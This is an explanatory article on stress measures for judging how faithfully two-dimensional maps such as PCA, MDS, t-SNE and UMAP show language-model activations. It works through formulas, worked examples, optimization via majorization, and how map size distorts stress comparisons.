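# Stress as a measure of how faithfully a two-dimensional map shows neural network activations

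## Activations, distances and two-dimensional maps

Stress measures how far the distances between points on a map depart from the distances between the same points in the original space. Statisticians introduced it in the 1960s for multidimensional scaling (MDS), a family of methods for drawing a map from a table of distances. It is now also useful to researchers who study neural networks. A language model turns the text it processes into lists of numbers, often several thousand numbers each. Because nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, researchers draw each list as a dot on a flat map and judge similarity by how close the dots are. These judgments can be wrong if the map distorts the distances, and stress is one way to check for that distortion.

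### What an activation is

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector on its own. Each part adds its output to the vector, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, so each token position has one vector that runs through the whole model and changes at every layer. That vector's value after a given layer is an activation, which many papers call a hidden state or the residual stream.

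A model's designers fix the number of coordinates in its activations when they build it. The eight models studied in *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their activations have between 3,072 and 5,120 coordinates. An activation needs this many because it holds whatever the model will later use about a token, such as its meaning, its grammatical role and its place in the text. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes a common hypothesis that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space, and that these directions are almost at right angles to one another. This would leave room for more concepts than there are coordinates, whereas a flat map has room for only two directions at right angles.

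### Which layer, which token, averaged or not

A model with 32 layers produces 65,536 activations when it reads a text of 2,048 tokens, so anyone drawing a map has to choose which ones to include.

The first choice is which layer to take the vectors from. Schiekiera and colleagues leave out layer 0, where the vector depends only on the token, not the surrounding text. Ning and colleagues saved vectors at six points inside every layer, including the separate outputs of attention and the MLP before the model adds them to the running total. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for two common model families, a widely used library returns the raw vector for every layer except the last, which it returns after normalization. Normalization rescales the vector, so distances in the last layer are not comparable with distances in earlier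 layers.

A sentence of twenty tokens yields twenty activations per layer. To draw one dot per sentence, a researcher can use the last token's activation, average over all the tokens, or keep the largest value of each coordinate (max pooling). No option is best in every case. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained simple classifiers on activations to detect environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news. Their best environmental classifier used the last token, and their best social and governance classifiers used max pooling. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging and max pooling behave alike while the last token can be unstable. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports the opposite ranking,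 with the last token ahead of max pooling in every case. However, it took the maximum over token-by-token scores along a direction fitted only to last tokens, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

For single words, researchers must also choose the surrounding text. Schiekiera and colleagues collected activations for 5,000 nouns in four ways: inside the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", inside the instructions for two word-association tasks, and as an average over 50 ordinary sentences containing the noun. The choice of what to average over affects which variation a map shows. Ning and colleagues averaged over text samples to see the effect of position in the text, and over positions to see differences between samples. A map of averages can look tidy even if the individual activations behind each dot vary widely.

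### From activations to a table of distances

Suppose a researcher has settled these choices and holds N activations of D coordinates each. The most familiar distance between two of them, x and y, is the straight-line or Euclidean distance:

d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_D − y_D)²)

Other definitions of distance exist, such as one based on the angle between two activations. The choice matters, partly because a few very large activations can outweigh all the others. Under any definition, each pair gets one number. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and the distance from x to itself is zero, so N activations give N(N−1)/2 distances. Seven weekdays give 21 distances, and the 5,000 nouns give 12,497,500. Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000 pairs to compare the similarities in such tables. Ning and colleagues used 64 texts of 2,048 tokens each for one of their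 models, which gives 131,072 activations at a single capture point and about 8.6 billion pairs.

A table of the Euclidean distances between activations is enough to rebuild the cloud of activations exactly, except for its position, its orientation and whether it is a mirror image. A map has its own distance table, with an entry e for each pair of dots, so it can be compared with the cloud even though the cloud has 4,096 dimensions and the map has two.

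By the strictest standard, a map is faithful when e equals d for every pair. Weaker standards are often enough. One requires only that e be proportional to d, since a map can be printed at any size. Another requires only that pairs farther apart in the original space also be farther apart on the map. A still weaker one requires only that each dot keep the same nearest neighbours.

A two-dimensional map almost always has to distort some of the distances between activations. Three points that all lie at distance 1 from one another form an equilateral triangle, which fits on a page. Four such points form a pyramid with triangular faces, which can't be flattened without changing some of the distances. If the four points are drawn as a square, the sides are equal but the two diagonals are 41% longer. The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out in *Visualizing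 Data using t-SNE* that ten dimensions can hold 11 points at equal distances from one another. The common mapping methods differ in which distances they distort.

### What the common methods keep

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations spread most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those already found. A PCA map plots the activations along the first two directions, or components. Of all linear projections onto a plane, it keeps the largest share of the total squared spread, called the explained variance. Projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so dots far apart on the map stand for activations that are far apart, but dots close together may stand for activations that differ greatly along later components. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich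 and colleagues, 2025), the first two components kept only 6.6% of the variance in 768-number language model vectors representing 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia.

MDS starts from the distance table. Metric MDS moves the dots until the map distances match the original distances as closely as possible over all pairs, near and far, usually by minimizing some form of stress. Classical MDS, an older variant with an exact solution, gives the same map as PCA when the distances are Euclidean. Non-metric MDS matches only the order of the distances. Because MDS tries to fit every pair, it works poorly when all the distances are similar, as they tend to be in high dimensions. On the Wikipedia paragraphs it produced a fuzzy cloud, and de Bodt and colleagues could find no useful structure in it.

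t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is designed to keep neighbouring points close together on the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton convert each original distance into a probability of selecting one point as the other's neighbour, which is high for close pairs and practically zero for distant ones. A setting called perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, controls roughly how many neighbours count. The algorithm then computes similar probabilities from the map and moves the dots to reduce the mismatch. It penalises placing true neighbours far apart much more than placing distant points close together. The formula for the map's probabilities also allows moderately distant points to sit much farther apart than they did originally. This opens gaps between clusters, and the width of a gap does not indicate the original distance.

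UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also works from neighbours. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and weights each link by distance, relative to how crowded the point's surroundings are (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018). The layout then pulls linked dots together and pushes other dots apart until they settle. McInnes and colleagues call the setting for how tightly dots may pack an "essentially aesthetic parameter". They also warn that UMAP can find structure in noise, especially in small samples. UMAP pulls dots together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters look more compact. De Bodt and colleagues advise against reading distances between clusters on either kind of map.

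### Two pictures of the same data

These differences matter because the methods can produce conflicting maps of the same data. *Necessary but not Sufficient* (Machado, Behrisch and Telea, 2025) gives an example in its first figure, which sets an Isomap map beside a t-SNE map of FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. Each image is a list of 784 pixel values. Isomap is a relative of MDS that replaces straight-line distances with distances along the curved surface on which the data appear to lie. In one region, the Isomap map spreads the images of a single class widely, as if they were not very similar, while the t-SNE map packs the same images into a tight group. In another region, two classes, coloured red and orange, overlap on the Isomap map but are clearly separated on the t-SNE map.

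Looking at the two pictures can't settle which is right, because no one can see the 784-dimensional cloud to compare them with it. Viewers' preferences are also a poor guide. De Bodt and colleagues cite user studies in which people preferred eye-catching maps, and clear separation between classes is part of what makes a map eye-catching. But if the red and orange classes overlap in the original space, a faithful map has to show them overlapping. The only independent check is the original distance table, and it has millions of entries, far too many to compare by eye, so the comparison has to be summarized in a score.

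The many scores for rating maps favour different maps. De Bodt and colleagues rated maps of four datasets by the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the map preserved, and by the correlation between original and map distances. The t-SNE maps did best on neighbours, and the PCA and MDS maps did best on the correlation. A ranking of maps therefore means little unless we know what the map is for. Stress is one of the scores that compare distances, and Machado and colleagues show by experiment that a map with good stress can still misrepresent the data.

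### What people read from a map

A map's purpose depends on what its readers infer from it. Five kinds of inference are common in work on language models, and they depend on different parts of the distance table.

Clusters are the pattern people most often read from these maps. Ning and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and LLaMa, two families of language models, attention outputs and MLP outputs fall in separate regions of the map. They saw this separation with both PCA and UMAP, which makes it less likely to be an artifact of one method. Identifying clusters requires distances within a group to be smaller than distances between groups, but neither has to be exact.

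Some readers look at individual neighbours instead and take the dots nearest to a word or paragraph as the items most similar to it. On the t-SNE map of Wikipedia paragraphs, for example, small clusters for individual countries appear within a larger topic of world countries. This kind of reading depends only on the smallest distances, which are a tiny fraction of those in the table.

A map must preserve more to show the order of points along a line. In PCA maps by Ning and colleagues, activations progress visibly from early layers to late ones. They also plotted how activations in GPT-2 change with position in the text, where earlier work had found a helix, a shape that does not fit in a plane. They kept six PCA directions and plotted all 15 pairs, and the pattern was visible in every plot. Any one of those plots would have shown a curve but missed most of its shape.

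Outliers depend on the largest distances, and may be real or produced by the method. When Ning and colleagues repeated a UMAP map of LLaMa six times with different random choices, stray dots appeared in three of the maps. In one map, the dots were so far out that nearly everything else shrank into a small patch.

The fifth reading is the circle, as when activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, conclude that this ring is seven separate states in a circular arrangement, rather than a continuous scale on which a point between Monday and Tuesday means late Monday. They tested three language models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days sit 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such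 as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Activations from ordinary web text gathered at the seven days and left the stretches between them empty. A circle also doesn't show how the model calculates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle too, but works out "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition and converts the sum back to a position on the circle in its late layers. A map with very low stress would show both circles correctly without revealing either finding.

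## The stress function and its variants

For each pair of points, stress takes the difference between d, the distance between their activations, and e, their distance on the map. It squares these differences and adds them up over all pairs. Every variant contains a sum of this kind, but the variants differ in what they divide the sum by, whether they take a square root, and whether they use the original distances themselves or only their order.

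### Raw stress

The plain sum, with a weight for each pair, is raw stress:

raw stress = Σ wᵢⱼ (dᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ)²

Here i and j are two of the N activations, and Σ is the sum over all N(N−1)/2 distinct pairs. The original distance between activations i and j is dᵢⱼ, and the straight-line distance between their dots on the map is eᵢⱼ. The weight wᵢⱼ, which is zero or more, sets how much an error on that pair counts. A weight of zero leaves the pair out, which helps when its distance is missing. De Leeuw (2021) notes in *Least Squares Euclidean Multidimensional Scaling* that the original definition of stress had no weights. Setting every weight to 1 has the same effect, since all pairs then count equally.

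Because the errors are squared, a distance that is too long counts the same as one that is too short by the same amount, and a single error of 2 adds as much to raw stress as four errors of 1. Moving, turning or mirroring the map changes no distances, so raw stress stays the same. But a raw stress of, say, 500 is hard to interpret, because the sum grows with the number of pairs and quadruples if all the distances double, both on the map and in the original space.

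### Dividing the sum

The usual remedy is to divide by another sum of squared distances. Normalized stress uses the original distances for this and then takes the root:

normalized stress = √( Σ (dᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

A normalized stress of 0.2 means that the root-mean-square error is a fifth of the root-mean-square original distance. When all the dots sit on one spot, every map distance e is zero and normalized stress is exactly 1. Normalized stress has no upper limit, because the dots can be arbitrarily far apart. Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* that a survey of mapping methods wrongly gave the range as 0 to 1.

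Resizing the map also changes normalized stress, because it changes e but not d. Smelser and colleagues propose scale-normalized stress to fix this. It is the lowest normalized stress that resizing the map can produce, and unlike normalized stress, it always stays between 0 and 1.

Stress is originally the work of Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*. Two formulas that carry Kruskal's name divide by the distances on the map instead:

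Stress-1 = √( Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ)² / Σ eᵢⱼ² )

Stress-2 = √( Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ)² / Σ (eᵢⱼ − ē)² )

The symbol d̂ ("d-hat") is the original distance after some transformation. The simplest choice is no transformation, so d̂ = d. The symbol ē is the average map distance, so the denominator of Stress-2 measures how much the map distances vary around their average. A reference page on these measures, signed djmw (1998), gives the rule of thumb that Stress-2 is about twice Stress-1. The rule fails when the dots are all about equally far apart, because the denominator of Stress-2 is then close to zero. The same page shows that Stress-1 and normalized stress have the same value when the map is scaled to the best size for each.

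### Using only the order

Suppose three activations A, B and C have original distances AB = 2, AC = 3 and BC = 4. A map places their dots on a line, with AB = 1, AC = 3 and BC = 2. BC was originally longer than AC, but on the map it is shorter.

Non-metric stress measures how far the map distances are from being in the right order. It replaces the original distances d with fitted values d̂, which are the numbers closest to the map distances that never fall when d rises. Statisticians call this procedure monotone or isotonic regression. In the example, AB keeps its map distance of 1. AC and BC have map distances of 3 and 2, which fall where they should rise, so both get a fitted value of 2.5. The squared differences are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, the squared map distances add up to 14, and non-metric stress is √(0.5/14) = 0.189.

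Non-metric stress is therefore Stress-1 with d̂ fitted to the order of the distances. The division by map distances is essential here because without it, a program could shrink the whole map to a single point, set every fitted value to zero and report a perfect fit, as Groenen and Borg (2013) explain in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*.

For any map, non-metric stress is never higher than scale-normalized stress, because the non-metric fit uses the best-fitting values that keep the original distances in order, and the original distances multiplied by a constant are always among the options. For the three activations, normalized stress is 0.415, scale-normalized stress is 0.333, and non-metric stress is 0.189. A map can therefore have low non-metric stress even when its distances have large errors.

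A Shepard diagram shows these differences. It is a scatter plot with one dot for each pair of activations, plotting the original distance on the horizontal axis and the map distance on the vertical axis. On a perfect map, all the dots lie on the diagonal line e = d, and normalized stress measures how far they are from it. Scale-normalized stress allows the line to have a different slope, provided it still passes through the origin. Non-metric stress allows any curve that never falls. For a PCA map, every dot lies on or below the diagonal, because projection cannot lengthen a distance.

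Spearman's rank correlation also summarizes the order, without fitting a curve. It is the ordinary correlation between the pairs' ranks by original distance and their ranks by map distance. It is 1 when the two orders agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In the example, the ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, which gives 0.5. Smelser and colleagues call this number the Shepard goodness score and group it with the stress measures, although a high score is good and a high stress is bad. For a dataset of 178 wines, each described by 13 numbers, they report 0.36 for an MDS map and 0.001 for dots placed at random. They take 0.36 as a sign of good preservation, although it leaves many pairs out of order.

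### Four points that cannot lie flat

A regular tetrahedron of four activations, each at distance 1 from the others, is a good test case for these formulas. The four activations form six pairs, so the squared original distances add up to 6.

On a square with sides of length 1, only the two diagonals are wrong, each by √2 − 1 = 0.4142:

raw stress = 4 × 0² + 2 × 0.4142² = 0.3431

normalized stress = √(0.3431 / 6) = 0.239

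A slightly smaller square does better, because it makes the sides a little too short in exchange for diagonals that are less too long. The best size has sides of 0.8536 and diagonals of 1.2071:

raw stress = 4 × 0.1464² + 2 × 0.2071² = 0.0858 + 0.0858 = 0.1716

scale-normalized stress = √(0.1716 / 6) = 0.169

No flat map of these four points has lower stress, according to de Leeuw. Another natural drawing puts three dots at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the fourth in the middle. At its best size the triangle has sides of 1.1830, and the middle dot lies 0.6830 from each corner:

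raw stress = 3 × 0.1830² + 3 × 0.3170² = 0.1005 + 0.3014 = 0.4019

scale-normalized stress = √(0.4019 / 6) = 0.259

Both drawings would mislead a reader. The square makes diagonally opposite activations look less alike than adjacent ones, and the triangle makes one activation look more central than the rest. In the original space, all pairs are equally far apart and no activation is more central than the others. The activations can also be placed on the corners of the best square in three equally good ways, which differ in which pairs lie on the diagonals, so a program's choice among them is arbitrary.

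The table gives each measure for the square with sides of 1. For Stress-1 and Stress-2 it leaves the original distances untransformed.

| Measure | Compares map distances with | Divides by | Root | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stress | original distances | nothing | no | 0.343 |
| Normalized stress | original distances | squared original distances | yes | 0.239 |
| Scale-normalized stress | original distances, at the best map size | squared original distances | yes | 0.169 |
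| Stress-1 | original distances | squared map distances | yes | 0.207 |
| Stress-2 | original distances | squared deviations from the average map distance | yes | 1.225 |
| Non-metric stress | fitted values in the same order | squared map distances | yes | 0.169 |

Stress-2 is almost six times Stress-1 here, far from the rule of thumb, because the map distances take only two fairly similar values. The measures based on order have a different problem, because all six original distances are equal. There is no order to preserve, so the rank correlation is undefined. The non-metric value of 0.169 assumes that equal original distances must receive equal fitted values. Some programs let the fitted values differ, which gives every possible map of these four points a stress of zero. Distances between real activations are seldom exactly equal, but when they are nearly equal, very small differences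 decide their order, so the order carries little information.

### One name, several formulas

Authors often use the same name for different formulas, sometimes within a single work. Smelser and colleagues define normalized stress without the square root in a summary table and with it in the main text. The square with sides of 1 scores 0.057 without the root and 0.239 with it. De Leeuw also omits the root, to save computation, and multiplies the sum by one half. The stress of the best square is given as 0.0143 in one chapter of the book and as 0.0286 in another, which omits the half. Taking the square root of the second value gives 0.169.

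Groenen and Borg's survey has a similar gap. It gives Kruskal's formula without the square root, then reports a stress of 0.18 for a map of 36 Morse code signals, based on how often 598 listeners confused them. If 0.18 came from the printed formula, taking the root would give 0.42. It is more likely that 0.18 already includes the root, as in Kruskal's definition, but a reader cannot tell from the formula.

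Taking the square root never changes which of two maps scores better, but it can make the same map look worse, since a stress of 0.03 becomes 0.17. The choice of denominator matters more, because normalized stress and Stress-1 can rank two maps differently if the maps differ in size. A published stress value is therefore of little use without its formula.

### From Torgerson to majorization

The first widely used form of MDS did not involve stress. Warren Torgerson's classical MDS, from the 1950s, has an exact solution because it fits inner products computed from the squared distances, not the distances themselves. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard, who wanted to know how quickly a learned response fades as a new stimulus becomes less like the original, devised a way to build a map from the order of the similarities. According to Groenen and Borg, Shepard's method had no formula for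 how well the map fitted, and Kruskal supplied one. Smelser and colleagues credit Shepard with introducing stress, but Groenen and Borg's account fits better with de Leeuw's history of the subject.

Kruskal's program moved the dots in whichever direction made stress fall fastest. That direction is undefined when two dots coincide. In 1977 de Leeuw published a method that avoids the difficulty, called majorization, which replaces one hard minimization with a series of easy ones. Multiplying out the squares in raw stress shows where the difficulty lies:

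Σ (d − e)² = Σ d² + Σ e² − 2 Σ de

The original distances are given, so Σ d² is a constant. Σ e² is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of the dots' coordinates, so its lowest point is easy to calculate. The term −2 Σ de makes stress harder to minimize because e is not squared there, and each e is the square root of an expression in the coordinates.

The program starts from some placement of the dots, perhaps a random one, and records the direction of the line between each pair. Then, only in the part of raw stress that has a minus sign, it replaces the distance e between two dots with their separation measured along that fixed direction. This separation is never greater than e, so the replacement never lowers the total. The result is a bowl-shaped function that lies on or above raw stress everywhere and touches it at the current placement.

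Next the program moves the dots to the placement at the bottom of the bowl. With equal weights, dot i moves to the average of its present position and a set of points, one for each other dot. Each of these points lies in the direction from the other dot to i's present position, but at exactly the original distance from the other dot. All the dots move at the same time.

This move cannot increase stress. The bowl's height equals the stress at the old placement. The new placement is at the bottom of the bowl, so the bowl is no higher there, and stress there is no higher than the bowl. The program then builds a new bowl around the new placement and repeats the process until the improvements become negligible. Starting from the square with sides of 1, a single move gives the square with sides of 0.8536 and reduces raw stress from 0.343 to 0.172, after which further moves change nothing.

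### Why the lowest stress is hard to find

Majorization never increases the stress, so it can end in a local minimum, which is a placement that no small movement of the dots improves, even though a quite different placement would have lower stress.

De Leeuw's book gives an example from a 1997 paper by Michael Trosset and Rudolf Mathar. The four original points are the corners of a square, so a perfect flat map with zero stress exists. De Leeuw ran majorization from 1,000 random starting placements, and 599 runs found the perfect map. The other 401 ended at a rectangle with two neighbouring corners swapped and a normalized stress of 0.259. Moving those two points past each other would lead to the perfect map, but the first part of the move makes other distances less accurate. At that failure rate, five independent starts would all miss the perfect map about once in a hundred tries.

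For the tetrahedron, de Leeuw in 1988 took the triangle with a dot in the middle to be a local minimum, but the later book calls this a "bad mistake". Trosset and Mathar showed that stress falls in certain directions from there, but so gently at first that the usual test doesn't detect it. In 100,000 random starts, all but four runs reached the square, and those four were still at the triangle when they hit the limit of 1,000 steps. A run can therefore stop at a poor map because progress is slow, even where no local minimum exists.

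How serious the problem of local minima is depends on the number of dimensions. On a line, the best positions follow from the order of the points, so the task is to find the best order. There are more than a billion trillion possible orders for 22 points, which is roughly the largest number of points that Groenen and Borg report for an exact general method. In two dimensions local minima are common, and they become less common as dimensions are added. De Leeuw proves in *Fitting Distances by Least Squares* that they disappear when N points are placed in N−1 dimensions. This result doesn't help in drawing a flat map, because the difficulty comes from restricting the map to two dimensions.

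Demaine, Hesterberg and colleagues (2021) proved in *Multidimensional Scaling* that finding the arrangement with the lowest stress is NP-hard. A fast method that always found it would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which none is known. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of distances. A large group of points anchors the centre of a line and forces smaller groups, which represent statements in the puzzle, to settle on one side or the other. Each group's side stands for true or false, so a method that always found the lowest-stress arrangement would also solve the puzzle.

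The theorem covers maps on a line and a version of stress that measures each error relative to the original distance, so it does not directly settle the case of equal weights in a plane. It also concerns the worst case, and Demaine and colleagues note that ordinary methods seem to work well in practice. They give a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum stress, in any fixed number of dimensions, when the largest original distance is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest. Its running time grows so steeply with the precision that it is mainly of theoretical interest.

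The stress that an MDS program reports for a map of 5,000 nouns is only an upper limit on the lowest possible stress. Running the program from several starting placements and keeping the best result lowers this limit, but its distance from the minimum remains unknown.

### Minimizing stress and scoring other maps

MDS uses stress to place the dots. Researchers also compute stress on finished maps from methods that don't use it. The calculation requires only the two distance tables, so it works equally well for maps made with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, or by hand.

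A PCA map has the same units as the activations, and no distance on the map is longer than the corresponding distance between activations. Its normalized stress is therefore at most 1, and enlarging the map somewhat usually reduces the stress. The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map don't have these units. The map's overall size comes from the algorithm's internal settings and affects its normalized stress. For these maps, only scale-normalized stress, non-metric stress or the rank correlation gives a meaningful score.

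Smelser and colleagues compared methods in this way on 24 datasets, with ten runs for each method that depends on a random start. t-SNE had lower scale-normalized stress than MDS in 0.4% of trials, UMAP in 1.2% and Isomap in 4.2%. This is expected because MDS was the only method designed to minimize this score. However, PCA had lower stress than MDS in 14.2% of trials. MDS could in principle have produced the PCA map, or an enlarged copy of it, so in each of those trials it did not reach the lowest possible stress. PCA maps are quick to compute, and they are a good check on an MDS result and a sensible starting placement for MDS.

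t-SNE and UMAP are meant to keep neighbours together, and a map can do this well but still have a poor stress score. Smelser and colleagues defend scoring such maps by stress, arguing that it shows how closely a newer method resembles a well-understood one. Stress is also informative because people read distances from these maps whether or not the algorithm was designed to preserve them, and it measures how wrong those readings are on average over all pairs.

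## Why resizing a map changes its stress

Enlarging a map by a factor a multiplies every map distance e by a but leaves the original distances d unchanged, so normalized stress changes. A reader still draws the same conclusions from the map, because a group that was twice as wide as its neighbour is still twice as wide, and each dot keeps the same nearest dots. This assumes that both axes grow by the same factor. Many plotting programs stretch the axes by different amounts to fill a frame, which alters the ratios between distances and produces a different map.

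### How the score moves

At enlargement a, the formula becomes:

normalized stress = √( Σ (d − a·e)² / Σ d² )

Multiplying out the square shows how it depends on a:

squared normalized stress = 1 − 2a (Σ de / Σ d²) + a² (Σ e² / Σ d²)

When a is 0, all the dots sit on one spot and the stress is 1. As a increases, the middle term at first grows faster in size than the last one, so stress falls. The last term grows with the square of a, so it eventually grows faster than the middle term. Stress then rises without limit, almost in proportion to a when a is large. The squared stress is a parabola, so it has a single minimum and returns to 1 at twice the best factor. A map more than twice its best size therefore has higher stress than one with every dot in the same place.

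The three activations with original distances of 2, 3 and 4 had distances of 1, 3 and 2 on their map, which gave a normalized stress of 0.415. Enlarging the map changes the stress to 0.333 at 1.36 times that size, 0.557 at twice the size and 6.01 at ten times the size.

A second map of the same activations has distances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. It reverses the order of the true distances and is much too small. At this size, its stress is 0.915, worse than the first map's. If both maps are ten times larger, its stress is 0.525 and the first map's is much worse.

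The ranking flips because the two curves cross. All such curves start together at 1, and any two of them can meet only once more. Ahmed, Erten and colleagues (2024), in *Size Should Not Matter*, work out where, for a weighted form of stress common in network drawing. With equal weights, the crossing lies at

a = 2 (Σ de − Σ de′) / (Σ e² − Σ e′²)

where e and e′ are the distances on the two maps. Here it is at 2.41. Far beyond the crossing, the term with a² dominates, and normalized stress simply ranks maps by how small they are.

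As three maps are enlarged by the same factor, their stress curves cross at most three times, so at most four of the six possible rankings can occur. Resizing each map separately can produce all six. Smelser and colleagues show that resizing changes the ranking of MDS, t-SNE and random maps of a well-known table of iris measurements. The random map has the lowest normalized stress once all three are more than about nine times their original size.

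### The best size

The stress is lowest where the slope of the parabola is zero:

−2 Σ de + 2a Σ e² = 0, so a = Σ de / Σ e²

Putting this factor back into the formula gives scale-normalized stress:

squared scale-normalized stress = 1 − (Σ de)² / (Σ d² · Σ e²)

The fraction is a squared cosine. To see this, write all the original distances as one long list, with an entry for each pair of activations, and all the map distances as another list in the same order. Each list is a vector with N(N−1)/2 coordinates, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is

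cos = Σ de / √(Σ d² · Σ e²)

Scale-normalized stress is therefore √(1 − cos²), the sine of that angle. Enlarging the map lengthens one vector without turning it, so the angle stays the same. The stress is zero only when the two lists are proportional. For the three activations, the cosine is 19/√(29 × 14) = 0.943, which gives the stress of 0.333. A cosine close to 1 can make the fit seem better than it is, since a cosine of 0.99 gives a stress of 0.14.

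Statisticians call this cosine the congruence coefficient. The reference page *congruence coefficient* recommends it over the ordinary correlation between the two lists of distances, because correlation first subtracts each list's average, which discards information about proportions. Suppose three activations lie on a line with pairwise distances of 1, 2 and 3, and a map shows them as a triangle with sides of 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1 even though the shape has changed, while the cosine is 0.993 and scale-normalized stress is 0.12.

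Smelser and colleagues print the factor with a different denominator, Σ d² instead of Σ e². This must be a mistake, because when the map doubles in size, the factor needed to correct it must halve, but the printed factor doubles. For the three activations, the printed factor is 19/29 = 0.66, which would shrink the map and raise its stress from 0.415 to 0.591. The correct factor is 19/14 = 1.36. An earlier workshop version, *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (Smelser, Miller and Kobourov, 2024), contains the same mistake. Their line of derivation just before the printed factor leads to Σ e², and *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (Takaeda, 2026) cites their work but prints the correct version. The mistake probably didn't affect their experiments, because the printed factor would have made the scores change when the maps grew, and the scores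 in their results don't change.

Stress-1 has a different best factor because it divides by the map distances, which grow as the map is enlarged. Damrich and Kobak (2026), in *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data*, give this factor as Σ d² / Σ de. In the example, it is 1.53 instead of 1.36, but the stress is 0.333 for both measures, each at its own best size.

The MDS program in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns Stress-1 without resizing the map first, according to Damrich and Kobak. The map is then at the best size for raw stress, which is slightly smaller than the best size for Stress-1. A returned value s converts to scale-normalized stress as √(s² / (1 + s²)), so 0.45 becomes 0.41. This conversion is valid only for a map that minimizes raw stress, so it does not work for a t-SNE or UMAP map.

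None of this mathematics is new. djmw derived the same expression for Stress-1 in 1998, and experts in network drawing told Ahmed and colleagues that the best factor was known in their field by the 1990s. But many papers left it out. Ahmed and colleagues examined 44 papers on network drawing that discuss or use stress, and only six clearly explained how they dealt with size. The correction has since begun to spread. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark* uses it, and *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) uses scale-normalized stress as its standard form.

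### How much size affects real comparisons

Smelser and colleagues studied the problem in three experiments on 24 datasets of tables, images, texts and artificial shapes, each with up to 5,750 points and 1,617 dimensions.

The noise test started with a finished map and moved its dots at random in 50 steps, adding more noise each time. Each step also resized the map by a random factor between 0.1 and 10. A useful measure should get steadily worse as the noise destroys the map. Scale-normalized stress, non-metric stress and the rank correlation mostly did so. Normalized stress varied erratically and sometimes improved as the map deteriorated. Some of this was inevitable, because random resizing disturbs any measure that depends on size. The other measures still detected the noise, which is the more informative result.

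The second experiment, which compared each method with MDS, also included random maps of dots scattered in a square with sides of 1. The table shows how often each method beat MDS. Only normalized stress gave different results when every map was made ten times larger, so each of the other measures has just one column.

| Method | Normalized stress, original size | Normalized stress, ten times larger | Scale-normalized stress | Rescaling by largest distance | Rank correlation | Non-metric stress |
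|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 12.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| UMAP | 16.7% | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| PCA | 4.2% | 83.3% | 14.2% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| Isomap | 25.0% | 37.5% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Random | 0.0% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When both maps were enlarged tenfold, random dots had lower stress than the MDS map in 79.6% of trials. A finished MDS map is already at the bottom of its parabola, the size where its stress is lowest. If that stress is 0.2, enlarging the map tenfold raises it to 8.8. A random map in a square with sides of 1 is often far too small, so the same enlargement can bring it closer to its best size.

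Map size can distort stress scores even when maps are left at the sizes that programs produce. In the 2024 experiments on 22 datasets, random dots had lower (better) normalized stress than t-SNE maps in 83.3% of trials at those sizes. A map that is far too small scores just under 1 whatever its layout, so it beats any map more than twice its best size, which scores above 1.

Ahmed and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiments above, found an even clearer failure in network drawing, where the original distance between two nodes is the number of steps between them. One program, NEATO, minimizes stress but gives its coordinates in pixels, so its drawings are large. On 1,000 small networks, the weighted form of normalized stress ranked random drawings first every time. Correcting for size put NEATO first, another drawing program second and the random drawing last on 96.1% of the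 networks.

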